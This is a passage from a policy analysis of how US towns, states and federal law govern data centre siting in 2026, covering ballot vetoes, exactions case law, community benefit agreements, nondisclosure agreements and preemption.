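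Getting a question onto the ballot can be difficult. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected a petition because it lacked legal descriptions of the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Independence, a judge ruled that voters could not challenge an ordinance granting tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, petitioners thought the city's data centre ordinance was too weak. The council responded by repealing it, which temporarily left the city without the rules the petitioners had wanted to strengthen.

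### Port Washington's voter-approval rule

Residents can gain a formal veto without a change to the zoning code, as they did in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The city had approved a tax increment district for a $15 billion data centre campus. In such a district, the extra property tax from a development pays for its roads, pipes or incentives. In April 2026, residents voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require a referendum on any new district with a project cost or base value above $10 million.

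Business groups had sued in January to keep the measure off the ballot. Judge Adam Gerol dismissed their case on 19 October (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). The groups say the rule will drive away housing and ordinary businesses, and they may appeal. Their concern is reasonable as far as the threshold goes, because it is 1/1,500 of the cost of the campus that prompted the measure.

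The rule came too late for that campus. It was already under construction in September, when a county judge dismissed a separate challenge to its incentives (Schulz, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit challenging Port Washington data center TID*). The rule also gives voters no say over a company that needs no public money. Grove City, Ohio, went further in November by requiring a vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Every frontier campus would exceed at least one of those limits.

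### Where refused projects go

A developer that loses one vote usually tries another place, and places differ in their power to refuse. Suppose the developer proposes sites in rich and poor counties equally often, and that rich counties refuse 80 per cent of the time and poor ones 40 per cent. If it keeps trying until a county accepts, three-quarters of its projects will end up in poor counties, even though it never targeted them.

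Research on other facilities suggests this danger is real. Leah Stokes and colleagues (2023) studied wind farms proposed between 2000 and 2016 and found significant opposition to 17 per cent of the American ones. Opposition was more common and more intense where more residents were white. Stokes and colleagues argue that such resistance prolongs the use of fossil fuel plants, whose pollution falls more heavily on poorer and minority communities. Opposition therefore harms these communities even if nobody moves the wind farm.

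Paul Mohai and Robin Saha (2015) studied thirty years of decisions about where to put hazardous waste sites. They found that companies had mostly put the sites in existing poor and minority neighbourhoods, rather than such neighbourhoods forming around the sites afterwards. Companies tended to choose places that were already changing and where, Mohai and Saha suggest, residents were less able to resist.

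The evidence for data centres is much thinner. Miklian does not follow developers from a refused site to the next, and nobody else appears to have done so systematically. The university's interest in a site beside West Willow is one example of a possible move. In Georgia, *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) found that outcomes varied widely between counties and depended more on local political capacity than on consistent planning standards. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the November votes to a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years before most of these towns joined it.

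The pattern may differ this time, because small and politically conservative towns have refused as firmly as liberal ones. If almost every town refuses, developers will look for places with very few residents, which would reduce the total harm from noise. They may also look for places that badly need the money.

### The case for local refusal

People who will live beside a campus for decades have a strong claim to decide whether it is built. Caltech's *Data Centers and Community Priorities* (2026) calls it a basic principle of local self-government that residents should have a meaningful role in deciding what companies build and on what terms. Residents often know things that a developer's consultants don't, such as which wells run low in August. They also have reason to distrust a process that starts in private. In Waterloo, Iowa, residents pressed for a moratorium after learning that the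 city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

Critics of neighbourhood vetoes usually complain that a small, unrepresentative group overrides everyone else. That is a reasonable complaint about the Boston hearings, where a few speakers opposed homes that the wider electorate seemed to favour, but a weak one when three-quarters of a town's voters choose a ban. For most people, a zoning hearing is also the only time a company building AI has to ask their permission for anything, and it would be odd to dismiss their answer because they gave it in the wrong forum.

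A town has good authority over its own noise, water and subsidies, but a few thousand voters have no special authority to decide whether a country builds more AI or less. That is a better objection to the neighbourhood veto than the one based on property rights. Landowners can fairly object that their neighbours are voting on someone else's property, and Reason reports that Tyler Vincent, a commissioner in Utah, argued that people "can do what they would like to do with their property". But zoning has limited that freedom since *Euclid*, and a campus that needs new power lines and public incentives places a much greater burden on its neighbours than a barn does.

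### Power bills and dangerous models

Most recorded opposition concerns matters within the town's authority. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) analysed 798 posts and more than 100,000 comments about data centres on Reddit. It sorted the arguments against data centres into four groups: water, power and other resources (42.8 per cent), disputed siting and secrecy (34.2 per cent), political opposition (13 per cent), and corporate or political accountability (8 per cent). None of the groups was about the danger from advanced models, though some comments within them may have been.

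The study of council meetings can't settle the question, because Rauh and colleagues had no category for AI risk. Their "safety" category covers fires, hazardous materials and emergency services. An NBC exit poll reported by Whalen (2026) in *Voters across the country reject data centers* can't settle it either. In that poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the poll asked about the two together, so someone worried about extinction and someone worried about an electricity bill would have given the same answer.

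Whatever the neighbours' motives, their veto does not reliably stop the right projects. Neighbours will fight a 100-megawatt data centre with loud fans beside a suburb, even if it only streams films. They may never hear of one the same size that trains a frontier model in a desert, with quiet cooling and its own power supply. The largest training clusters do tend to attract attention because they need the most electricity and land, so the veto is at best a crude test for scale.

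The veto may even make training harder to monitor. If opposition to higher power bills pushes developers to generate their own electricity, inspectors will be less able to detect hidden clusters by the power they draw from the grid.

The neighbourhood veto's measured effect in slowing AI in general is small so far. Miklian's central estimate of 7.9 percentage points, applied to the 110 projects that faced early restrictions, comes to about nine fewer construction starts among 898 projects, and the true number could be zero. The estimate omits projects that developers never proposed because a county had already barred them, and the bans that voters passed in November came too late to affect it. The total could therefore grow considerably.

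Even if neighbours had a much stronger veto, a developer might be able to spend enough to persuade them not to use it. One per cent of New Carlisle's estimated capital cost is $393 million, which would pay for a lot of quiet cooling and subsidies for electricity bills.

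## Bargaining over approval, and capture

Neighbours who can stop a campus can also demand payment for allowing it. In *The Economics of Zoning Laws* (1985), William Fischel described zoning as a town's right to keep a use out, which a developer can buy with money, land or public works.

If a town can trade exemptions from its zoning rules for concessions, it gains by making the rules stricter than it needs. Suppose a town would be content with a 500-foot setback. If its code requires 500 feet, a developer who complies doesn't have to offer anything more. If the code requires 1,500 feet, most developers will need an exemption, and the board can ask for a park or a fire engine in exchange for waiving 1,000 feet it never wanted. A conditional use permit gives the board similar leverage, since a company can't know what will satisfy the board until it asks. Nobody appears to have documented a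 county tightening a data centre rule to gain this leverage, though officials would be unlikely to admit doing so.

Courts in many states forbid contract zoning, in which a town board promises a rezoning in return for something. In 1987 a New York judge voided the sale of the Coliseum, a convention hall at Columbus Circle, because the buyer would have paid $57 million less without permission for a bigger building. The judge held that a government can't collect a cash premium for a zoning benefit. But the city could trade zoning benefits for public amenities. Since 1961 it had let developers add floor space if they built public plazas. In a 2000 survey, Jerold Kayden counted 503 of the resulting public spaces and judged about 41 per cent to be of marginal use.

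A local government that starts with a loose rule has to bargain for a stricter one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) compares ten agreements between local governments and data centre developers. In Frederick County, Maryland, industrial zoning allows noise of up to 70 dBA, and the developer voluntarily agreed to 55. Since sound falls by about 6 decibels with each doubling of distance, a neighbour would otherwise have to live more than five times as far from the same fans to get the same reduction. If the county's code had already set the limit at 55 dBA, the county could have used its bargaining power to get something else.

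### Who wants the deal

Fiscal zoning means choosing land uses by comparing the taxes they pay with the services they need. Data centres look very good by that test because they employ few people and add no children to local schools. Loudoun County has estimated that they bring in $26 of tax for every dollar it spends on services for them.

The sociologist Harvey Molotch argued in *The City as a Growth Machine* (1976) that landowners, developers and allied officials run local politics around their shared interest in more intensive land use, while the burdens fall on everyone else. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* describes how local leaders in Prineville, Oregon, set aside land for development decades before Facebook arrived. Molotch's coalition and Fischel's homeowners want opposite things, and judging by the November ballots, the coalition seems to have lost control of this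 issue in many towns.

Officials in the growth machine often pay companies to come, and most research suggests they pay too readily. Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change the location decisions of 2 to 25 per cent of the firms that receive them. Nathan Jensen estimated that 85 to 90 per cent of projects in a Texas tax programme would have gone ahead in the state without it. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar (2020) found that places that attracted a firm with a large incentive deal gained roughly the promised number of jobs in that firm's industry, but found no strong evidence of wider economic growth.

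Data centres may be an exception. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using the state's data centre tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Servers are expensive, owners replace them often, and many states exempt them from sales tax, so a state without an exemption is at a disadvantage. A city's rebate may not have the same effect, because by the time a developer is talking to one city, it may already have chosen the site for its power lines.

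The distinction matters in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The city expects a data centre project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax and will rebate an estimated $529 million over 20 years. The company will pay $18 million into a community fund, or 3.4 cents for each dollar it gets back. At face value, and before the cost of services, the city keeps $489 million. Without the rebate, the city would keep $1 billion if the company came anyway and nothing if it didn't. The rebate therefore pays for itself only if there was at least a 51 per cent chance that the company would not have come without it. Virginia's estimate is well above that threshold, and Bartik's highest figure is below it.

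### What a town may ask for

An exaction is land, money or public works that a government requires in return for a permit. The Supreme Court has limited exactions in four cases, beginning with *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a 504-square-foot beach bungalow with a three-bedroom house. The commission agreed on the condition that they let the public walk across their beach, reasoning that the larger house would block the view of the ocean from the road.

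The Court ruled for the Nollans by 5 votes to 4. It held that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus" with the purpose that would justify refusing the permit. This condition had none, because letting people already on the beach walk along it would not help people on the road see it. Without such a nexus, Justice Scalia wrote, the rule resembles a ban on shouting fire in a crowded theatre that exempts anyone who pays the state $100. In a footnote he predicted that if governments could trade this way, they would write strict rules and then waive them in exchange for unrelated benefits, leaving the public with less protection than milder rules that nobody could trade away.

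*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) dealt with the size of the demand. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing supply store in Oregon, and the city asked for land for a public greenway and a cycle path. The greenway was somewhat related to flooding and the path to traffic, but the city had found only that the path "could" offset some of the extra car trips. The Court required "rough proportionality" between what a government takes and the effects of the project.

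Suppose a campus causes a third of the traffic that makes a $9 million road widening necessary. A demand for $3 million towards the road should pass both tests. A demand for the full $9 million would fail the proportionality test, and a demand for $3 million towards a swimming pool would fail the nexus test.

In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held that these tests also apply when a government denies a permit because the owner rejected its demand, and when the demand is for money. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his 14.9-acre property in Florida and offered to protect the rest. The district told him to shrink the project to one acre or pay for improvements to its own wetlands several miles away, and denied the permit when he refused. The Court reasoned that applicants are easy to coerce because a permit is often worth far more than what the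 government wants for it.

In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the Court unanimously extended the tests to fees set by legislatures. George Sheetz had paid a $23,420 traffic fee, set by a county schedule, to put a prefabricated house on his land. The Court did not decide how closely a schedule must fit each project. *Sheetz after Sheetz* (Hodges, 2026), written for the law group that backed Sheetz, reports that a California court then upheld the fee because the county had based it on traffic studies and growth forecasts. The state's supreme court removed that ruling's value as precedent, and the US Supreme Court declined to take the case again.

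A county that charged an AI developer for a model's possible harms would struggle with both tests. It would first have to show that it could refuse the permit because of those harms, which is doubtful under many state zoning laws. It would then have to estimate how much danger the campus added. A cap on training would probably not face these tests, because courts generally treat restrictions on use as ordinary regulation, not as exactions. The county would still need state authority to impose one.

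### Contracts instead of conditions

A town that wants more than the tests allow can negotiate a contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (2026) contrasts such agreements with ordinances. An ordinance goes through public comment and applies to every project that meets its definition, while an agreement covers one project and usually gives residents fewer chances to comment.

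In a development agreement, the local government typically promises not to change the rules while the developer builds. Because the developer has no right to that promise, the government can ask for more in return than the project's effects would justify. Courts have generally enforced such bargains. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that a developer that had agreed to mitigation terms in a settlement could not later challenge them under *Nollan*. *Koontz* also allows a board to offer a more generous deal alongside a lawful option, because an applicant who gets at least one lawful option has no claim. A community benefit agreement in the strict sense is a contract with residents' groups, so no government demands anything. But people use the term loosely, and nine of the ten agreements the federation compared have some other name.

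Frederick County is getting more than $110 million in exchange for freezing its zoning rules during construction. The money will go to school renovations, parks, a fire engine, farmland preservation and other projects. If the county had required the money as a permit condition, it would have had to explain how a data centre creates a need for school renovations. The developer has good reason not to contest the payment. If a campus would earn $1 billion a year after costs, $110 million is about 40 days' profit, and a lawsuit would take longer than that. The agreement also requires the developer to support a future state tax on equipment like its own.

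Other terms are weaker. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, secured $20 million and a water limit of 20,000 gallons a day, but its agreement sets no decibel limit and restricts noise complaints to one every two years. El Paso, Texas, may inspect once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. In DeKalb, Illinois, ordinances the city adopts after approval don't apply to the project unless the developer accepts them.

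Taxes appear in nine of the ten agreements, water in six and noise in five. The federation sorted the terms into 15 subjects, and none of them concerns what the computers do.

### Two bargains that go wrong

Even an honest and well-informed town can strike a bad bargain if the main effects fall outside its borders. The two examples below use invented figures, in millions of dollars, and assume that the town passes any payment on to the neighbours and that negotiating costs nothing.

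| $ million | Illustration 1: outsiders lose | Illustration 2: outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer | +100 | +100 |
| Effect on neighbours | −30 | −130 |
| Developer and neighbours together | +70 | −30 |
| Do they strike a deal? | Yes | No |
| Effect on outsiders | −400 | +400 |
| Net effect on society if built | −330 | +370 |

In Illustration 1, any payment between 30 and 100 leaves both the developer and the neighbours better off. If they settle on 65, each side gains 35. The payment only moves money between them, so society still loses 330.

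In Illustration 2, the neighbours need at least 130 to agree, but the developer will pay at most 100. They make no deal, and society forgoes a gain of 370. Outsiders could have covered the shortfall of 30 thirteen times over, but nobody represents them in the negotiation.

People who fear advanced AI think a frontier training cluster resembles Illustration 1. Even an unlikely disaster can have a large expected cost, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $400 billion has an expected cost of $400 million. People who expect new models to speed up medicine and make services cheaper think a cluster resembles Illustration 2. The two groups disagree about whether the largest number in the table is positive or negative.

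The best objection is that a company refused by one county may train the same model in the next, so the choice of site makes no difference to outsiders. The site then determines only who lives beside the cooling fans, and the local bargain handles that. This objection is persuasive when one county acts alone, but not if enough refusals reduce the total amount of training.

Subsidies don't solve the problem either. A state that paid the neighbours 30 would rescue the project in Illustration 2, but it would also speed up the project in Illustration 1. Many states instead benefit at their municipalities' expense. *Something Wired This Way Comes* (Zwick, 2026) compares data centres with fracking and finds that municipalities bear the infrastructure costs while states collect the revenue.

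### Capture by developers

Capture makes these bargains worse because it distorts even the local figures. Capture means steering a rule, or the people who administer it, to serve a private group instead of the rule's stated purpose. For data centres, the best-documented method is the confidentiality agreement, which bars officials from telling residents about a project. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia cases they examined. Spotlight PA (2026) obtained at least eight agreements signed by township, county and state officials in Pennsylvania.

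Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) follows one project in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. State officials signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024. Every member of the board that negotiated the deal also signed, as did at least five state senators and the parish assessor. The board approved the $3.6 billion campus on 23 April 2026 with little public discussion, and the state announced it in May. Residents learned at a town hall meeting in June that an environmental study would stay secret.

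Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, says the main reason for secrecy is securities law. The company is publicly traded, so an official who knew about a new campus could unwittingly break insider trading rules. He concedes that secrecy "just feels sneaky to people". State officials argue that companies wouldn't negotiate without it. But officials in nearby West Feliciana Parish refused to sign and still got a $10 billion data centre, with the incentives and the water and power agreements posted online. Although securities law may justify hiding a company's name for a while, it is a poor reason to hide a water study after the deal is public.

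The danger of a confidentiality agreement is that officials set the price before the people who will bear the cost can describe it, though the agreement doesn't prove that they made a bad deal. A board might believe the local cost is 30, as in Illustration 1, when it is actually 130. Secrecy also weakens a town's bargaining position when it competes with other towns. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), a note from an industry body, acknowledges that secret talks can help developers play one location off against another. If ten towns would each accept 30 and none knows what the others are asking, the developer has little reason to pay much more than 30.

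Type Investigations (2026) reports that a resident of Shreveport, Louisiana, asked her mayor and state legislators about a rumoured data centre and got no answer because all of them had signed confidentiality agreements. Officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, kept a $1 billion Meta project hidden for more than a year. Wisconsin Watch found confidentiality agreements in four of the state's seven largest pending projects and secrecy in the other three as well, so banning these agreements would only partly solve the problem.

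Pima County, Arizona, has a better rule. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* explains that all such agreements there expire 90 days before a public body votes, and the county must then disclose every detail. This allows confidential early talks but gives residents three months to check the figures. Pennsylvania's governor went further in August and banned the agreements for data centre projects at agencies he oversees.

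Developers can also use the cost of a lawsuit as leverage. Before Saline Township settled, its residents heard that it could face a $50 million judgment, or about $22,000 per resident. Even a weak case can frighten a town that size. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress in June, that would bar federal lawsuits over refusals based on documented findings. Developers could still sue in state courts, but they would lose access to federal permits for the project while the suit was pending.

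A public agency that relies on a company's payments may hesitate to enforce rules against it. In Warrenton, Missouri, a developer will pay the county sheriff's department $45 million over 15 years. The department may need the money, and nothing suggests that anyone intended a bribe.

### Capture by residents and by incumbents

Residents capture a rule when a small group uses it for private advantage, for instance by threatening to block a project over its water use when they really want a payment. No data centre case from 2025 or 2026 clearly fits. The crowds at data centre hearings don't qualify because most voters share their view. An agreement in Festus, Missouri, offers a voluntary buyout to homeowners within 1,000 feet of the data centre site, but this compensates them for a real burden. The Boston housing hearings provide stronger evidence of residents distorting a process.

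Incumbent AI firms could gain most from a strict limit that exempts existing sites. Independence, Missouri, created a small version of this advantage when it paused new applications but exempted the AI company Nebius's project, so Nebius can build while later applicants wait. There appears to be no public record of Nebius or any other AI company seeking a local restriction to shut out rivals. Such exemptions also have an innocent explanation, since courts protect projects that already have permits.

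A national limit would increase the temptation. If scarcity raised the price of using an H100 for an hour from $2.00 to $2.10, the owner of a campus with 800,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of New Carlisle, would earn an extra $700 million a year with all of them rented out full-time. It could spend a small part of that supporting the limit, alongside people who sincerely fear AI. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays.

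However, a freeze would also stop the same companies from building new campuses, not just keep out new rivals. An incumbent will probably welcome a limit only if it already has enough sites or expects to win exceptions. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to support limits for competitive advantage by applying safety rules to existing sites after a fixed period, or by taxing the extra value that an exemption creates.

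### Terms that should not be for sale

A town can reasonably trade landscaping for a playground because the same residents bear the loss and get the benefit, but it has no such authority over conditions that mainly protect people outside the negotiation. For a frontier training cluster, those conditions include protecting model weights from theft, testing for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents, and letting inspectors in without the company's permission. A county should not relax them in exchange for payment. The power to adopt later safety rules should not be traded away either, because a county that accepts a clause like DeKalb's gives up protection against dangers nobody has discovered yet.

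Fire protection and emission limits also belong there, even though their effects are mostly local, because firefighters, children and future residents bear the risk but don't sign the agreement.

Other fields already keep safety out of the bargaining, though they rarely forbid all exceptions. The model building code that most American jurisdictions use lets an official approve an unusual design if it is at least as safe as the standard one. A developer can replace one form of fire protection with another, but can't offer a public amenity such as a library instead. A county can negotiate over a reactor's taxes but not over its radiation limits, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets. The commission may exempt a reactor from a rule only in special circumstances and if the exemption creates no undue risk to public health.

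Air pollution law allows trading but keeps a minimum standard. Under the federal acid rain programme, a power plant can buy allowances to emit more sulphur dioxide, but it must still meet the limits that protect the air around it.

State law can also prevent a city from bargaining away money for safety services. In Warrenton, Missouri, the developer will pay most local bodies only a quarter of the equipment tax they would otherwise receive, but state law lets the fire and ambulance districts claim the full amount.

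Under Maryland law, a county can freeze its rules in a development agreement but still apply a later rule if it finds that doing so is essential to the health, safety or welfare of its residents. This exception would let Frederick County respond to a newly discovered fire hazard despite its $110 million deal. It would be less useful against a dangerous model, because the statute refers to residents of the county, and most of the people at risk would live elsewhere.

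## State and federal override of local siting decisions

People outside a county have no vote on its zoning permits, even if a model trained there could harm them. A state legislature or Congress represents more of them and can overrule the county through preemption, in which state law overrides local law, or federal law overrides both.

Local governments get their zoning power from the state, so a legislature can usually take it back, within the limits of the state's constitution. Congress can override zoning when it regulates interstate commerce, for example by having a federal agency license a data centre over a county's objections. But it can't order state or county officials to run the licensing or any other federal programme.

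The usual argument for local control is that land stays in one place. In *Land Law Federalism*, Ostrow (2012) points out that each parcel is also part of larger systems, such as ecosystems, motorways and telephone networks. A frontier training cluster is an extreme case, since it occupies one county but the models trained there can be used anywhere.

### Between local control and a state permit

Governments have tried many arrangements between leaving a decision to the county and taking it away altogether.

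| Arrangement | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local control | Local government | Data centres in Florida |
| Required procedures | Local government, under written standards and a deadline | Some apartment buildings in California |
| Restricted reasons | Local government, with review by a court | Cell towers since 1996 |
| State appeal | Local board, then a state committee | Affordable housing in Massachusetts |
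| State permit | State agency | Many power plants in California |
| No local limits | Developer, subject to state and federal law | Large data centres in West Virginia |

Florida's new law expressly leaves local governments in charge of planning and land development rules for large electricity users, according to ION Analytics' *DWM Data Center Legislative Tracker* (2026). In California, by contrast, a certificate from the state energy commission replaces a power plant's local, regional and state permits, and its federal permits as far as federal law allows, according to a state Assembly analysis. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Data Center Siting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would require a state certificate for data centres.

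A state can also influence siting without changing zoning. Arizona has stopped taking applications for its data centre tax relief until the end of June 2029, which makes every site in the state more expensive.

### Remedies borrowed from housing

States that wanted more homes than their suburbs would allow developed three main tools. California's 2017 streamlining law uses two of them, objective standards and deadlines. A city that has approved too few homes must approve certain apartment buildings that meet its objective standards. These are standards that need no personal judgment and that anyone can check against an outside benchmark. A 40-foot height limit qualifies, but a rule that buildings must suit the neighbourhood's character does not. The city has 60 days to identify any conflict with its standards, or 90 days if the project has more than 150 homes. If it misses the deadline, the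 law treats the project as compliant.

The third tool is an appeal to the state. Under a 1969 Massachusetts law, which voters kept in a 2010 referendum, a developer of partly affordable housing can ask the local zoning board for a single permit that covers all local approvals. If the board refuses, and less than 10 per cent of the town's homes count as affordable, the developer can appeal to a state committee, which weighs the town's concerns against the region's need for housing. A town can generally regain its freedom to refuse by reaching the 10 per cent threshold.

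De Boer (2026), in *State Intervention in Local Zoning*, draws on this history to argue for a "light preemption" framework for data centres. States have offered data centres tax incentives but have mostly left siting to local governments, whose zoning codes were written for less demanding industries. De Boer argues that this makes approvals unpredictable for developers and leaves residents with strained infrastructure. States constrained local housing decisions through procedural mandates and objective standards without abolishing local zoning, and de Boer thinks they could do the same for data centres.

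A bill introduced in the Kentucky General Assembly (2026) illustrates the procedures a state might require. It defined a special administrative permit and a public "community impact report", in which a licensed engineer would set out a project's effects and the developer's commitments. It also defined the covered facilities partly by load factor, which is average electricity use divided by peak use. A site that peaks at 100 megawatts and averages 70 has a load factor of 70 per cent, above the bill's 60 per cent threshold. Clusters that train day and night would meet this threshold, as would many other steady users of power.

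Light preemption would have helped in Franklin, Kentucky, where people could not agree on which listed use covered a data centre. It would do less in a county that doesn't want one, because a standard can be objective and still impossible to meet. Montgomery County's 500-foot setback required no personal judgment. California had the same problem with backyard homes. It began pressing cities to allow them in 1982, but many cities set minimum lot sizes and parking rules that few owners could satisfy, and in 2019 the legislature banned the minimum lot sizes. A state that starts with light preemption may therefore have to either accept exclusion by other means or control the content of local rules.

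Planners also have reason to be wary of a checklist because ten campuses can each meet the county's limits on noise and water but together exhaust an aquifer or overload a regional grid. A board with discretion can refuse the tenth, while an official applying fixed standards has to approve it unless the standards account for the first nine. A ninety-day deadline may be long enough to review an apartment building, but a rural county with two planners might need more time to check the studies for a one-gigawatt campus.

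### Which way the states are moving

West Virginia has gone furthest in favour of developers. A 2025 law bars counties and cities from limiting large data centres "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Legislators cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. The law also leaves the host county 30 per cent of the property tax from these projects, so the county loses its veto and much of the money it might have bargained for.

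Other states restrict local governments through older and more general law. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that the state planning code does not let a municipality suspend development applications while it revises its rules. Pennsylvania municipalities must also make room for every lawful use, so they cannot ban data centres entirely. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) cites federal laboratory research that found 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data centre capacity in Pennsylvania, more than in any other state and over 21 times what already operates there. Virginia's zoning statutes likewise give counties no express power to adopt a moratorium.

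States can also block data centres in towns that want them, which overrides local choice as fully as West Virginia's law does in towns that oppose them. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt one project that already had approval. She said she would otherwise have signed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later imposed a temporary statewide moratorium by executive order, citing effects on the environment and the economy.

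Christian Britschgi argues in Reason that preemption will not help data centres. He says it worked for housing because state politicians favour growth more than suburban councils do, but on data centres states and localities are "joining in one crackdown". Polling supports him, with 71 per cent of Americans saying they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that newly elected governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting development.

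Britschgi calls federalism the industry's best hope, which is plausible because a developer needs only a few willing places. In spring 2026 the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously despite local protests to advance a 40,000-acre data centre, 33 times the size of Amazon's campus in Indiana.

Zwick expects states to be more assertive. He concludes from fieldwork with municipal planners in five states with shale gas that outright bans on fracking invited state preemption, while targeted rules survived. He advises planners to treat data centres as heavy industry and to regulate their specific effects.

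Texas fits his account well. Voters in Denton banned fracking in November 2014, and within seven months the state passed a law overriding the ban. The pattern was different elsewhere. New York's highest court upheld town bans in 2014, and the state then prohibited fracking itself. Pennsylvania's legislature overrode local zoning in 2012, but the state supreme court struck down much of the override the next year. Colorado's supreme court threw out two city bans in 2016, but the legislature gave local governments more control in 2019.

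A ban thus provokes preemption when the industry has more support in the state capital than in the town. San Marcos, Texas, which has banned data centres, may soon test this. The Texas legislature meets again in January 2027, but Texas is one of the nine states whose incoming governor campaigned on restrictions. Britschgi seems closer to the truth for now, although opinion moved 29 points in a year and could move back.

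### What federal law has changed

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres and the equipment that serves them. The order covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training, inference, simulation or the production of synthetic data. It treats these uses alike, so officials don't have to distinguish training from the others. As an executive order, it can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a county's zoning code.

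Developers can sometimes avoid local zoning by building on federal land. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that the order also called for construction on suitable federal sites. The Energy Department has chosen four, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, which are much like the sites proposed for Special Compute Zones. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, but a private company that leases the land has a weaker claim to immunity. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a private mine in a national forest, though it assumed that the state couldn't control the use of the land. By that reasoning, a county might enforce a noise limit against a data centre on federal land but probably couldn't use zoning to exclude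 it.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, is a much larger change to federal permitting. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that it passed the Senate 62–33 and the House 249–176 and amends the main federal laws on environmental review, clean water, endangered species and historic preservation. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) lists twelve subjects covered by the version senators released in September, and local zoning is not one of them.

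Most data centres are on private land, so developers still need state and local approval. Justin Teresi, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by Liu and colleagues, expects these local powers to remain the basis for moratoria. But the act reduces some state powers, including the ability to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate power lines. It also promises local governments technical help in assessing projects, though the details are unclear.

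The act will probably affect siting mainly through electricity. New grid connections in areas with limited capacity commonly take four to seven years, according to Gibbs, and some utilities quote up to ten. If the act gets more power lines built, more places will suit a large campus as well as Saline did, and a developer refused by one county could more easily build in another. Counties would keep their formal veto, but it would have less effect on whether the cluster gets built.

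The act also addresses the common complaint that data centres raise electricity bills. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that large computing sites must pay all the transmission costs assigned to them. The federal energy regulator has 90 days, until early March 2027, to propose rules for sharing these costs. If the rules work, people will have less reason to oppose a campus over their electricity bills, and those who oppose it because of the AI trained there will lose some allies.

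On federal land, the act could make decisions harder to reverse. It limits the government's ability to withdraw approval from projects that already have a final permit, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Lavelle (2026), in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*, reports that opponents fear the act will lock in the Trump administration's decisions there. The same limit that would protect a wind farm from a hostile president could prevent a later administration from withdrawing approval for a training cluster at a site it considered unsafe, depending on how courts read any exceptions.

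Some members of Congress want to strengthen local control. Ripon Advance reports that Representative Rob Bresnahan's bill would limit developers' lawsuits and make a community benefit agreement a condition of federal tax incentives. The Office of Senator Markey's *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, a discussion draft, would require a federal commission to consult zoning boards and other authorities. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* urges Congress to make clear that the president can't use emergency powers to override zoning.

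Others expect Congress or the president to override local refusals. Scott Segal of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told Bloomberg Law that data centres are "too important" for none to be built. Gas pipelines provide a precedent, since a federal certificate lets a pipeline company take private land along its route. But a pipeline has to cross many places, and one refusal can make the rest of the route useless. A data centre needs only one site, so the case for overriding any particular county is weaker.

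A local limit aimed at AI training may be more exposed to federal action than an ordinary data centre rule. A December 2025 executive order called for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but spare state laws on data centres. The order also told agencies to look for funds they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws", and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, noted that this part has no exception for data centres. Unlike a county noise limit, which is clearly a data centre rule, a state ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would regulate AI even if the state put it in its zoning statute.

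### Cell towers

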